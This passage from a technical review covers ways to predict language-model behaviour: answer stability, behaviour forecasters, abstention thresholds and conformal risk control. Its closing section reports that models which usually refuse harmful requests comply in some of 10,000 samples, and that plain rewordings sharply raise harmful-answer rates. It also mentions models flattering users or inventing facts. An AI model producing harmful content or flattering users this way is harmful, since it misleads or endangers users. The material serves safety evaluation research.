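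The researchers scored the stability of each prompt's answers from 0 to 1 by how similar the lists were, with more weight on the top of the list. Stability varied much more between prompts than between services, countries or topics. Four language models then described each prompt from its text, including whether it asked for opinions or facts, how many items it requested and whether the answer depended on the place or date. These descriptions, together with the prompt's topic, language, length and source, explained only about a fifth of the variation in stability between prompts. Of the features the models described, only subjectivity had a clear effect. After adjusting for the other features, average similarity was about 0.2 higher for objective prompts than for subjective ones.

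Explaining a fifth of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between predicted and actual stability. A predictor this accurate could help a developer decide which prompts to run repeatedly, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a prompt needs no repeats. The researchers also had to leave out some features that might matter. One was ambiguity, because the four models differed so much in which prompts they labelled ambiguous. In other research, labels for ambiguity have improved predictions of errors.

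The contrast with the general scales is therefore suggestive, but the two studies differ in more than the property they predict. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions and a flexible predictor, whereas Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used a linear regression on 188 prompts. The latter study also didn't use the 18 demand scales, so it doesn't show how well those scales would predict stability. The services it tested also search the web, so some of the variation may come from the search results.

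A prompt's results on other services or in other countries seem to predict its stability better than its description does. The stability of a prompt's answers for one combination of service and country correlated at about 0.63 with its stability for the others. But the answers themselves can differ between services. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it and always gave the same three other sports. An assessor trained on ChatGPT's record could predict ChatGPT's answer perfectly and still be wrong about Perplexity's in every run.

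The study also shows that a training label can require many runs. Suppose an assessor is trained to predict which item a service most often names first. Eight runs almost always identify that item when it leads the next by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead is 10 points or less, eight runs identify it only about half the time, and 25 runs only about 60% of the time. Many training labels for close cases would therefore be wrong, unless the assessor were trained to predict the share of runs in which each item comes first.

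### Forecasts from one completed run

The Behavior Forecasters that Levy and colleagues introduced in June 2026 also learn from a model's past behaviour, but they read one completed run before making a prediction, so they cannot help someone decide whether to run the model. They are meant to replace the many further runs otherwise needed to find out whether an answer is stable and what it depends on.

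The researchers trained forecasters for two tasks. The first is to predict how often the answer from one of ten runs recurs in the other nine. If seven runs answer "true" and three answer "false", each "true" gets a label of 6/9 and each "false" gets 2/9.

In the second task, the forecaster predicts which parts of the prompt the answer depends on. The researchers removed one part at a time, such as a piece of evidence, and ran each shortened prompt ten times. If c is the share of runs that give the answer with the full prompt and c′ the share without the part, the label is

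(c − c′) / c,

with negative values set to zero. If the answer appears in nine of ten runs with the full prompt and three of ten without a certain sentence, the label for that sentence is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.67. The researchers used only prompts for which at least 70% of the original runs agreed, so that ordinary variation wouldn't look like the effect of removing something. These labels require a great deal of compute. A prompt with 14 removable parts takes 150 runs, but the developer pays this cost only once, for the training data.

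Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for OLMo-3-7B-Think and for Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller reasoning model. Each forecaster starts as a copy of the model it predicts. The prompts came from FEVEROUS (factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia), RuleTaker (logic puzzles) and, for OLMo only, TreeCut (mathematical word problems). They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same prompt, reasoning and answer but were not trained on the task. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values.

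| Model and task | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: will the answer recur? | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OLMo: which parts matter? | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen: will the answer recur? | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen: which parts matter? | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The forecasters did better in every row and, by the researchers' estimate, used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. For OLMo's repeatability, however, most of the advantage came from the logic puzzles, where the forecaster's correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.07 for Claude. On the factual claims, Claude did slightly better than the forecaster, at 0.61 compared with 0.58. None of them did well on the mathematical problems, where the forecaster's correlation was only 0.14.

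### What the forecasters use

Levy and colleagues also trained versions of OLMo's forecasters with something missing:

| Version | Will the answer recur? | Which parts matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecaster | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Without the reasoning | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Prompt only | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Starting from random weights | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| OLMo's weights fixed, only the final predictor trained | 0.48 | 0.25 |

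As noted earlier, forecasts of repeatability depend heavily on the reasoning. Levy and colleagues say that removing the reasoning also substantially hurts forecasts of which parts matter, but the correlation for that task falls only from 0.72 to 0.71. The prompt and the answer seem to contain nearly all the information that the forecaster uses for it.

The prompt alone might be enough for that task. The full forecaster reads the prompt again after the answer and makes its predictions during this second reading. The prompt-only version reads the prompt once, so it scores the first sentence before reading the rest. A fairer test would use a forecaster that reads the prompt twice with no answer in between. If it did almost as well as the full version, developers could predict which parts of a prompt matter before the model answers.

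The version that starts from random weights has no language ability before training, and its training set has fewer than 4,000 prompts, yet it predicts repeatability better than GPT-5.4 or Claude. This suggests that much of the prediction relies on something simple. It can't be only the source of the prompt, because the prompt-only version can use that too and does worse. The length of the reasoning is a plausible candidate, and a predictor that used only length would be a useful comparison.

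The forecasters transfer poorly to new kinds of prompt. Levy and colleagues trained OLMo's forecasters on two of the three datasets and tested them on the third, before and after up to about 600 steps of further training on it:

| New dataset | Will it recur? Before | After | Which parts matter? Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
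| Mathematical problems | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Without further training, the forecaster could not predict whether an answer to a logic puzzle would recur. Transfer was better between related prompts. A forecaster trained on other types of factual claim predicted the repeatability of answers about numerical claims with a correlation of 0.31, higher than either GPT-5.4 or Claude achieved. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require training on a much wider range of tasks.

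### Predicting decisions from an inferred belief

A record of a model's answers can also come from a single case. If a model thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, one would expect it to recommend a test, accept a bet that the patient is ill, and choose "likely" on a questionnaire. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, can predict such varied responses (*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, September 2026).

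They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. If z is the inferred belief, a number between 0 and 1, the chance of a "yes" is given by

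logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z),

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). The constants α and β are different for each decision but the same for every case. Together they set the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the decision changes around that point.

Suppose the switch comes at a belief of 20%. With β = 4, the model recommends the test in 90% of runs if its belief is 30%, and in 4% of runs if its belief is 10%. With β = 1, the figures are 63% and 31%. Knowing the belief is nearly enough to predict the decision when β = 4, but leaves a lot of uncertainty when β = 1. The more capable models in the study behaved more like the β = 4 case, with decisions that switched close to a threshold.

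Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the most capable models, predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula on two areas and applied it to the third.

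The weaker models were also more sensitive to how a decision was presented. Some prompts described the same choice as a probability threshold, as the costs of two kinds of mistake, or as a bet. For example, a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking if the chance of illness is above 20%. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to say "yes" when the choice was presented as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

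In this study, a model is "predictable" on a case if an observer who has seen some of its answers about that case can predict the others. The observer can't do this from the input alone. The answers may all be wrong, so a model that consistently overestimates the risk of kidney disease could be just as predictable as one that judges it correctly.

A model can also score low and still be easy to predict. Concordance measures how well the predictions rank cases, so it is informative only when the model's answers differ between cases. If a model gave every patient almost the same probability and recommended the test to nearly everyone, its decisions would be easy to predict but hard to rank. This could explain some of the gap between weak and strong models. The researchers also left out cases in which they couldn't extract an answer to all 16 prompts, which removed 37% of the werewolf cases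 for Llama 3.1 70B. Failing to give a usable answer is also a kind of unpredictable behaviour, so the scores may overstate how predictable some of the weaker models are.

A few answers may be enough to estimate the belief. For the best models, a single numerical probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers together gave. But the belief can change from run to run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability from one run therefore predicts decisions that follow from the same reasoning better than it predicts decisions in a new run, where the model may reach a different belief.

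## Selective prediction and when to withhold an answer

Selective prediction is a way to act on a forecast that a model will probably get a question wrong. The system answers when a score for the input or the draft answer meets a threshold that the developer chooses, and otherwise abstains or refers the question to a person. The score can come from repeated runs, token probabilities, a probe or an assessor.

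### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c, which is between 0 and 1. If the answer has a chance p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper if c is less than 1 − p, so the system should abstain when

p < 1 − c.

Under Chow's rule, a system answers only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 1 − c, where c is how bad it is to withhold an answer relative to making an error. C. K. Chow worked on the problem for character recognition in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. If referring a question to a person is a fifth as bad as an error, c is 0.2 and the system should answer only when p is above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is then the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

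Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give a more general threshold in *The ACUTE Protocol* for cases where all four outcomes have different values. Let A be the benefit of withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it, and B the benefit of giving a right answer instead of withholding it. The system should answer when p is above A/(A + B). If a wrong answer about a drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.9. Chow's rule is the case where A is 1 − c and B is c.

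Both rules assume that p is the true probability, which nobody knows exactly. Good calibration isn't enough to choose which answers to withhold, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while assigning every answer the same probability, as predictor Z does in the earlier table. A forecaster that assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet it leads to perfect decisions at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, the system would withhold every answer.

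Subramani and colleagues score forecasters by the value of the resulting decisions, averaged over all thresholds. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a constant forecast equal to the model's overall accuracy scores at least 0.75. Across six models, the models' own probabilities scored 0.72 on multiple-choice questions, 0.53 on choosing software tools and 0.66 on summarising papers, all worse than the constant forecast. The best estimators based on activations scored 0.83, 0.88 and 0.78 on the same tasks.

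### Coverage and selective risk

Developers often can't quantify the harm of an error, but they can say what error rate they would accept. They can then describe the system by its coverage, which is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a model would get 200 of 1,000 prompts wrong. With a threshold, the system answers 700 of them and makes 35 errors. Coverage is 70%, and the risk falls from 20% to 5%. To achieve this lower risk, the system withholds 300 answers, of which 165 are wrong and 135 are correct.

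Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk values, and plotting all the pairs gives the risk–coverage curve. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the score picks out errors. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, a random score gives an AURC of about 0.20 and a perfect score gives about 0.02. For a model that is wrong 40% of the time, a perfect score gives about 0.09.

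### Setting a threshold on calibration data

Developers usually choose a threshold by testing candidates on prompts with known answers, called calibration data, and keeping the most permissive one that holds errors within the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its thresholds on held-out data, but does not claim that this guarantees a particular error rate. A threshold can meet the target by luck. If it lets through 100 calibration prompts and its true error rate is 8%, there is an 18% chance that its measured error rate will be 5% or less. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes will tend to choose one whose measured error rate is lower than its true rate.

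Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to correct for this when the loss can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. One such loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right answer or abstains. With n calibration prompts and a target of α, the developer picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

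With 999 calibration prompts and a target of 4%, the system may give at most 39 wrong answers on them.

The extra 1 stands for the next prompt, whose outcome nobody knows yet. If the developer did know it, they could choose the most permissive threshold that kept the average loss over all 1,000 prompts within 4%. The new prompt's expected loss would then also be at most 4%, provided it was equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The method instead counts the new prompt as an error, which is the worst case. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

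The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration prompts and the new prompt is equally likely. Prompts drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable, but the condition fails if new users arrive with different questions. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that lets through too many errors.

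### Why selective risk needs a different guarantee

The 4% target above limits wrong answers as a share of all prompts, including those the system doesn't answer. A system that answered only 100 of 1,000 prompts and got 35 wrong would meet it, although its selective risk would be 35%.

The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues doesn't suit selective risk, because a stricter threshold can raise that risk. If a system makes 5 errors in 100 answers and a stricter threshold withholds only ten correct answers, the risk rises from 5% to 5.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly for losses that can rise as the threshold gets stricter.

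*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for selective risk. For a target risk α, the method adds 1 − α for each wrong answer and subtracts α for each right one. The total is zero or less exactly when the selective risk is at most α. In the example with 35 errors in 700 answers and a target of 5%, the total is 35 × 0.95 − 665 × 0.05 = 0. The guarantee allows some excess over the target, but the excess is small if removing any one calibration prompt would barely move the threshold.

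That excess is a bigger problem for systems that rarely answer, because it has to be divided by coverage, as Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. An excess of one percentage point in average loss becomes 1.4 points of selective risk at 70% coverage and 10 points at 10% coverage. They also construct a case in which an earlier method, which picks the most permissive threshold with a total of −1 or less, exceeds its target even though all the data come from the same source.

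Their own procedure starts from a cautious threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, and limits how far the calibration data can relax it. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and at the cautious threshold the system answers half of all prompts with a certified error rate of 4%. With 1,000 calibration prompts, their formula lets the system relax the threshold enough to answer at most 33 more of them. The guarantee is sound, but coverage rises only from about 50% to at most 53%.

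Another approach is to calculate an upper confidence limit for the selective risk and accept a threshold only if the limit is within the target. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a method called COIN that works this way. Such limits require a lot of data when the target is strict. Even if the system makes no errors, it takes 59 answered prompts to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

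### What an average can hide

In the example with 700 answers, suppose 70 are about drug doses and these include 21 of the 35 errors. The risk for dose answers is 30%, while the risk for the other 630 is 2.2%. The system still meets a 5% target overall, and a valid guarantee on the average would not reveal the problem.

Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful reliability guarantee for every individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes this result for systems that predict a range for a number. If inputs vary continuously, a method guaranteed to be 90% reliable for each input has to give ranges of infinite average length, because the exact input has almost certainly never appeared before and similar inputs may not behave in the same way. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, its error rate on that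 prompt is either 0% or 100%, so limiting errors to 5% on each prompt would require the model never to give a wrong answer.

A developer can aim for a separate guarantee for each group of inputs. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, arrange prompts in a tree, with all prompts at the top and smaller groups below. Each group gets its own threshold, set with an upper confidence limit. The system tries the smallest group's threshold first, then those of the broader groups. It calibrates the broader groups' thresholds only on prompts that the smaller groups left unanswered. For 95% confidence in the guarantees for five groups at once, the method requires 99% confidence in each.

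The test used ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with a target error rate of 10%. Questions were grouped as easy, medium or hard by the model's own confidence.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Risk | Coverage, group thresholds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

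The error rate on the test half exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of 500 random splits with one threshold. With the group thresholds, it exceeded 10% in 3% of splits for Gemma and in none for Qwen and Llama. Salem and colleagues attribute the single threshold's failures to the small calibration set. But the test half had only about 586 questions, so its error rate could exceed 10% by chance even when the true risk was lower.

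In another test, they raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half after calibration. With a single threshold, Qwen's risk then exceeded the target in 47% of trials. Its average risk was 9.9%, which left little safety margin below the target. Using separate thresholds for the three groups, without the tree, eliminated these failures for Qwen and Llama.

Most of the tree's benefit came from answering less often. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until its coverage matched the tree's, the threshold protected the worst group about equally well in five of six comparisons. The tree's advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage automatically, whereas the researchers had to use the tree's coverage to set the matched threshold.

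The method protects only the groups that someone has defined, and small groups are hard to certify. At 99% confidence and a 10% target, a group needs at least 44 answered calibration prompts even if none is wrong. Prompts from a group that can't be certified fall back on a broader group's threshold, which controls only the average risk across that broader group. If questions about drug doses were such a group, they could still have a high error rate. The guarantee also depends on the set-up staying the same. When the researchers changed the prompt template to ask for reasoning, the risk under Qwen's old threshold rose to 20.3%.

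### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to say "I don't know" instead of adding a confidence threshold after training. The two approaches are hard to compare because models using them usually answer different numbers of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy gives far fewer wrong answers than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

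Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore adjust the threshold until both approaches have the same coverage. They then divide the difference in risk into two parts. If r₀ is the original error rate and C the coverage, the selective risk is

r₀/C − G_ans − ((1 − C)/C) × G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a threshold doesn't change any answers, so G_ans is 0. G_dis is 165/300, or 0.55. The formula gives 0.286 − 0.236 = 0.05, the same risk as calculated earlier.

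One study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. One of the training methods, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% when a threshold on semantic entropy decided when to abstain. TruthRL's advantage came from answering better, with an average G_ans of 5.1 percentage points.

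This suggests training a model only to answer correctly and then adding a threshold, a method Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. The table shows the average selective risk at matched coverage, with a probe supplying the confidence score.

| Training method | Risk after abstention training | Threshold on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (learns from "I don't know" labels) | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
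| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (adjusts its rewards during training) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which included two other reward settings. Its average advantage of 1.5 points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, where the advantage was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average.

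The stronger argument for a threshold is that a developer can change it later. TruthRL's rewards should in theory allow the same control. A model trained with them should, by the reasoning behind Chow's rule, abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 should move the cut-off to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 should move it to 25%. But coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points across the three settings in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 19%, 20% and 20% of one set of questions in the three settings. The training evidently taught it to abstain without teaching it to adjust to the reward for abstaining.

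Training for accuracy often made the models' own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama. A probe retrained on the new model was much less affected. A developer who updates a model should therefore refit the confidence score as well as reset the threshold.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

A model can estimate confidence in its own answers with little extra compute. In self-verification, the model answers a question, then rereads the question and its answer and judges whether the answer is correct. The confidence score is the probability it gives to "True" as opposed to "False". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this method with five small open models on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

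Phalod compared self-verification with two scores that require no second step. Both add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer option, and one divides the total by the number of tokens. The table shows the AUROC for detecting correct answers.

| Model and test | Average per token | Self-verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
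| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

With errors limited to 10%, the system using Qwen could answer 46% of ARC-Challenge questions with self-verification, compared with 1% using the average per token. On TruthfulQA, it could answer less than 1% with either score, but 12% with the total across tokens.

The ARC-Challenge result probably overstates how well self-verification works. Phalod chose each answer by its average log-probability per token, and Qwen2.5-7B was right only 60% of the time. In Salem and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3-4B got 87% of the same benchmark right when it chose between the option labels. Many of Qwen2.5-7B's "errors" may therefore have come from the scoring method, and a model can easily reject an answer that it would not have given if asked directly. Choosing answers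 by total log-probability instead seems to get more of them right, which would explain why that method's AURC for Qwen on ARC-Challenge was almost as good as self-verification's (0.154 compared with 0.143) despite its much lower AUROC.

Self-verification probably did poorly on TruthfulQA because a model that has learned a misconception will also use it to check its answer. Phalod offers a similar explanation but notes that the two tests differ in other ways. For the smallest model, TinyLlama, self-verification had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Developers should test self-verification on their own kind of question, and compare it with the total log-probability, before they rely on it.

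### Stopping partway through the reasoning

When a model reasons at length, deciding whether to abstain after it answers wastes the tokens spent on a failed attempt, while deciding beforehand leaves little information to go on. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes this decision at every token. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining r, the system stops as soon as the estimated chance of eventual success falls below r. This is Chow's rule applied at each token, with r = 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining.

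The estimate comes from a probe on the model's activations. To train it, the researchers let the model finish many solutions and label every position in each solution by whether the final answer was right. The probe thus learns to estimate, at each position, the chance that the model will reach the right answer. In the example of Robin Tunney and Mia Sara, a good probe's estimate would drop sharply right after the model wrote "Mia".

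Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, this rule is at least as good as deciding from the prompt alone. It isn't always better than checking at one later position, because a solution that seems likely to fail early on may still turn out to be correct. They tested the rule on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on the problems the system answers when it abstains on 90% of the set.

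| Model | No abstention | Decision from the prompt | Decision after 100 tokens | Decision at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

When the system abstained on only 10% of problems, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a system that decided from the prompt. The probes also worked well when trained on school mathematics and tested on OlympiadBench, or the reverse. The comparison doesn't include a probe that reads the finished solution, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the system loses by stopping early.

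The method also works for properties other than correctness. When the system abstained on 30% of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, none of its remaining responses was toxic.

### Predicting errors is not predicting instability

Zhang and colleagues score one answer per question, and Phalod and Salem and colleagues don't sample answers at all. Their results show how well a system can predict errors, but not whether the model would give the same answer again. Even when Zhang and colleagues use semantic entropy, which measures variation between runs, they judge it by how well it detects wrong answers. The two targets can call for opposite decisions:

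| What the model does with a question | Error rate | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same wrong answer every time | 100% | 0% |
| Gives the right answer half the time and one wrong answer otherwise | 50% | 50% |
| Gives each of two equally good answers half the time | 0% | 50% |

A system built to avoid errors should abstain on the question in the top row and answer the one in the bottom row. A system built to be consistent, such as one that applies the same policy to every customer, should do the reverse.

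The methods for setting thresholds would work for either target. To control instability, a developer could run each calibration prompt twice and count it as a failure if the runs disagree on the target property. Conformal risk control would then limit the share of all prompts that the system answers but that would give a different result on a second run. The score would also have to predict disagreement, as forecasts of the spread of a model's answers try to do. With such a score, the system could refer the locked-door prompt to a person but would still answer the request for a soup recipe in Polish every time.

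## Estimating rare behaviours that tests have not shown

A developer who tests a model on 3,000 requests and sees no failures can't conclude that it never fails. If each request has a chance p of causing a failure, n independent tests will all be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, so a model that receives a million requests a day could still fail on up to 1,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million clean tests. The formula assumes that the tests come from the same source as the later requests.

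Measuring a low failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. Estimating a failure rate p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p runs, or 100 million runs if the rate is one in a million.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Suppose a chatbot fails on average once per 10,000 requests. It might fail every time on one request in 10,000 and never on the rest, or it might have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on each request. Sending 10,000 different requests once each gives a 63% chance of seeing a failure in either case. Sending 100 different requests 100 times each also gives a 63% chance if every request carries the risk, but only a 1% chance if a few requests always fail, because the test covers only 100 different requests.

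Most models probably have both problems, so researchers try to estimate a failure probability for each input. The overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the inputs that users send. Ordinary tests of variation between runs can't measure low failure probabilities. The chatbot in the earlier example refused the nerve agent request in all hundred runs, but this is compatible with a 3% chance of compliance on each run.

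### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often models give harmful answers to requests they usually refuse. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each at a temperature of 1. None used a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

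| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on a single greedy answer, but Llama gives harmful answers to more of the requests over 10,000 samples.

With so many samples, even a very accurate judge could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model always refused. Olmo's result suggests that this judge makes such errors less often, because an error rate above about 2 in 100,000 would by itself have pushed Olmo's figure above 17.9%. False alarms therefore can't explain most of Llama's 74% unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's refusals much more often than Olmo's.

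### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a model produces a rare behaviour by sampling from an altered version in which the behaviour is commoner. It then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving response x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples of the altered model is

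(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Each response is weighted by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q is its probability under the altered model. If the altered model gives a harmful response 500 times as often as the original does, each occurrence of that response counts as 1/500.

Suppose a model can answer a request harmfully in two ways, with a list or with a story, and the total chance of a harmful answer is 0.1%. The table compares two altered models.

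| Response | Original model | Altered model A | Weight | Altered model B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful list | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful story | 0.0009 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 9 |
| Harmless | 0.999 | 0.5 | – | 0.4999 | – |

A hundred samples from model A will contain about 50 harmful responses, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 100, or 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 runs to match that standard error.

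Model B also produces about 50 harmful responses in a hundred samples, but 99% of such batches contain no stories. In those batches the estimate is about 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. The remaining batches contain at least one story, and a story's weight of 9 raises the estimate to at least 9%. The average over all possible batches is still correct, but that is little help to a developer who has only one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) warns that similar weights within a batch do not guarantee a good estimate, because the batch may contain no examples of one of the ways the behaviour occurs.

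Long responses make the problem worse because the weight of a response is the product of one ratio per token. If the ratio is 1.05 at every token, a 200-token response has a weight of about 17,000.

Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The reduction was larger for rarer behaviours. The method also worked for estimating how often models flatter users or invent facts when answering harmless questions. It requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only models that don't reason at length.

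The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary runs, leaving out requests for which those runs produced no harmful answer. That many runs can't measure anything much rarer than one in 10,000, so they can't confirm the far lower estimates the researchers also published, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

### Rewording changes the risk

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewrites of each of 309 requests. The rewrites kept the meaning and used no jailbreaks, yet the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance for Llama-3.1-8B was one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewrite.

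Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast, and the estimate for the original wording is too low to check. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites produced harmful answers at about the estimated rates. Even if the true rate for the original wording were one in 10,000, the riskiest rewrite would produce harmful answers 2,800 times as often. A developer who has measured the risk of one wording therefore knows little about the risk of another.

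### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The risk of a single prompt may be erratic, but the highest risks in a large collection can follow a regular pattern. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this pattern to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They first estimate each test query's chance p of producing the behaviour and convert it to a score,

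ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel shape, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

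The line has a simple consequence for the probabilities themselves. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest query in a hundred has a one in a million chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third at each step:

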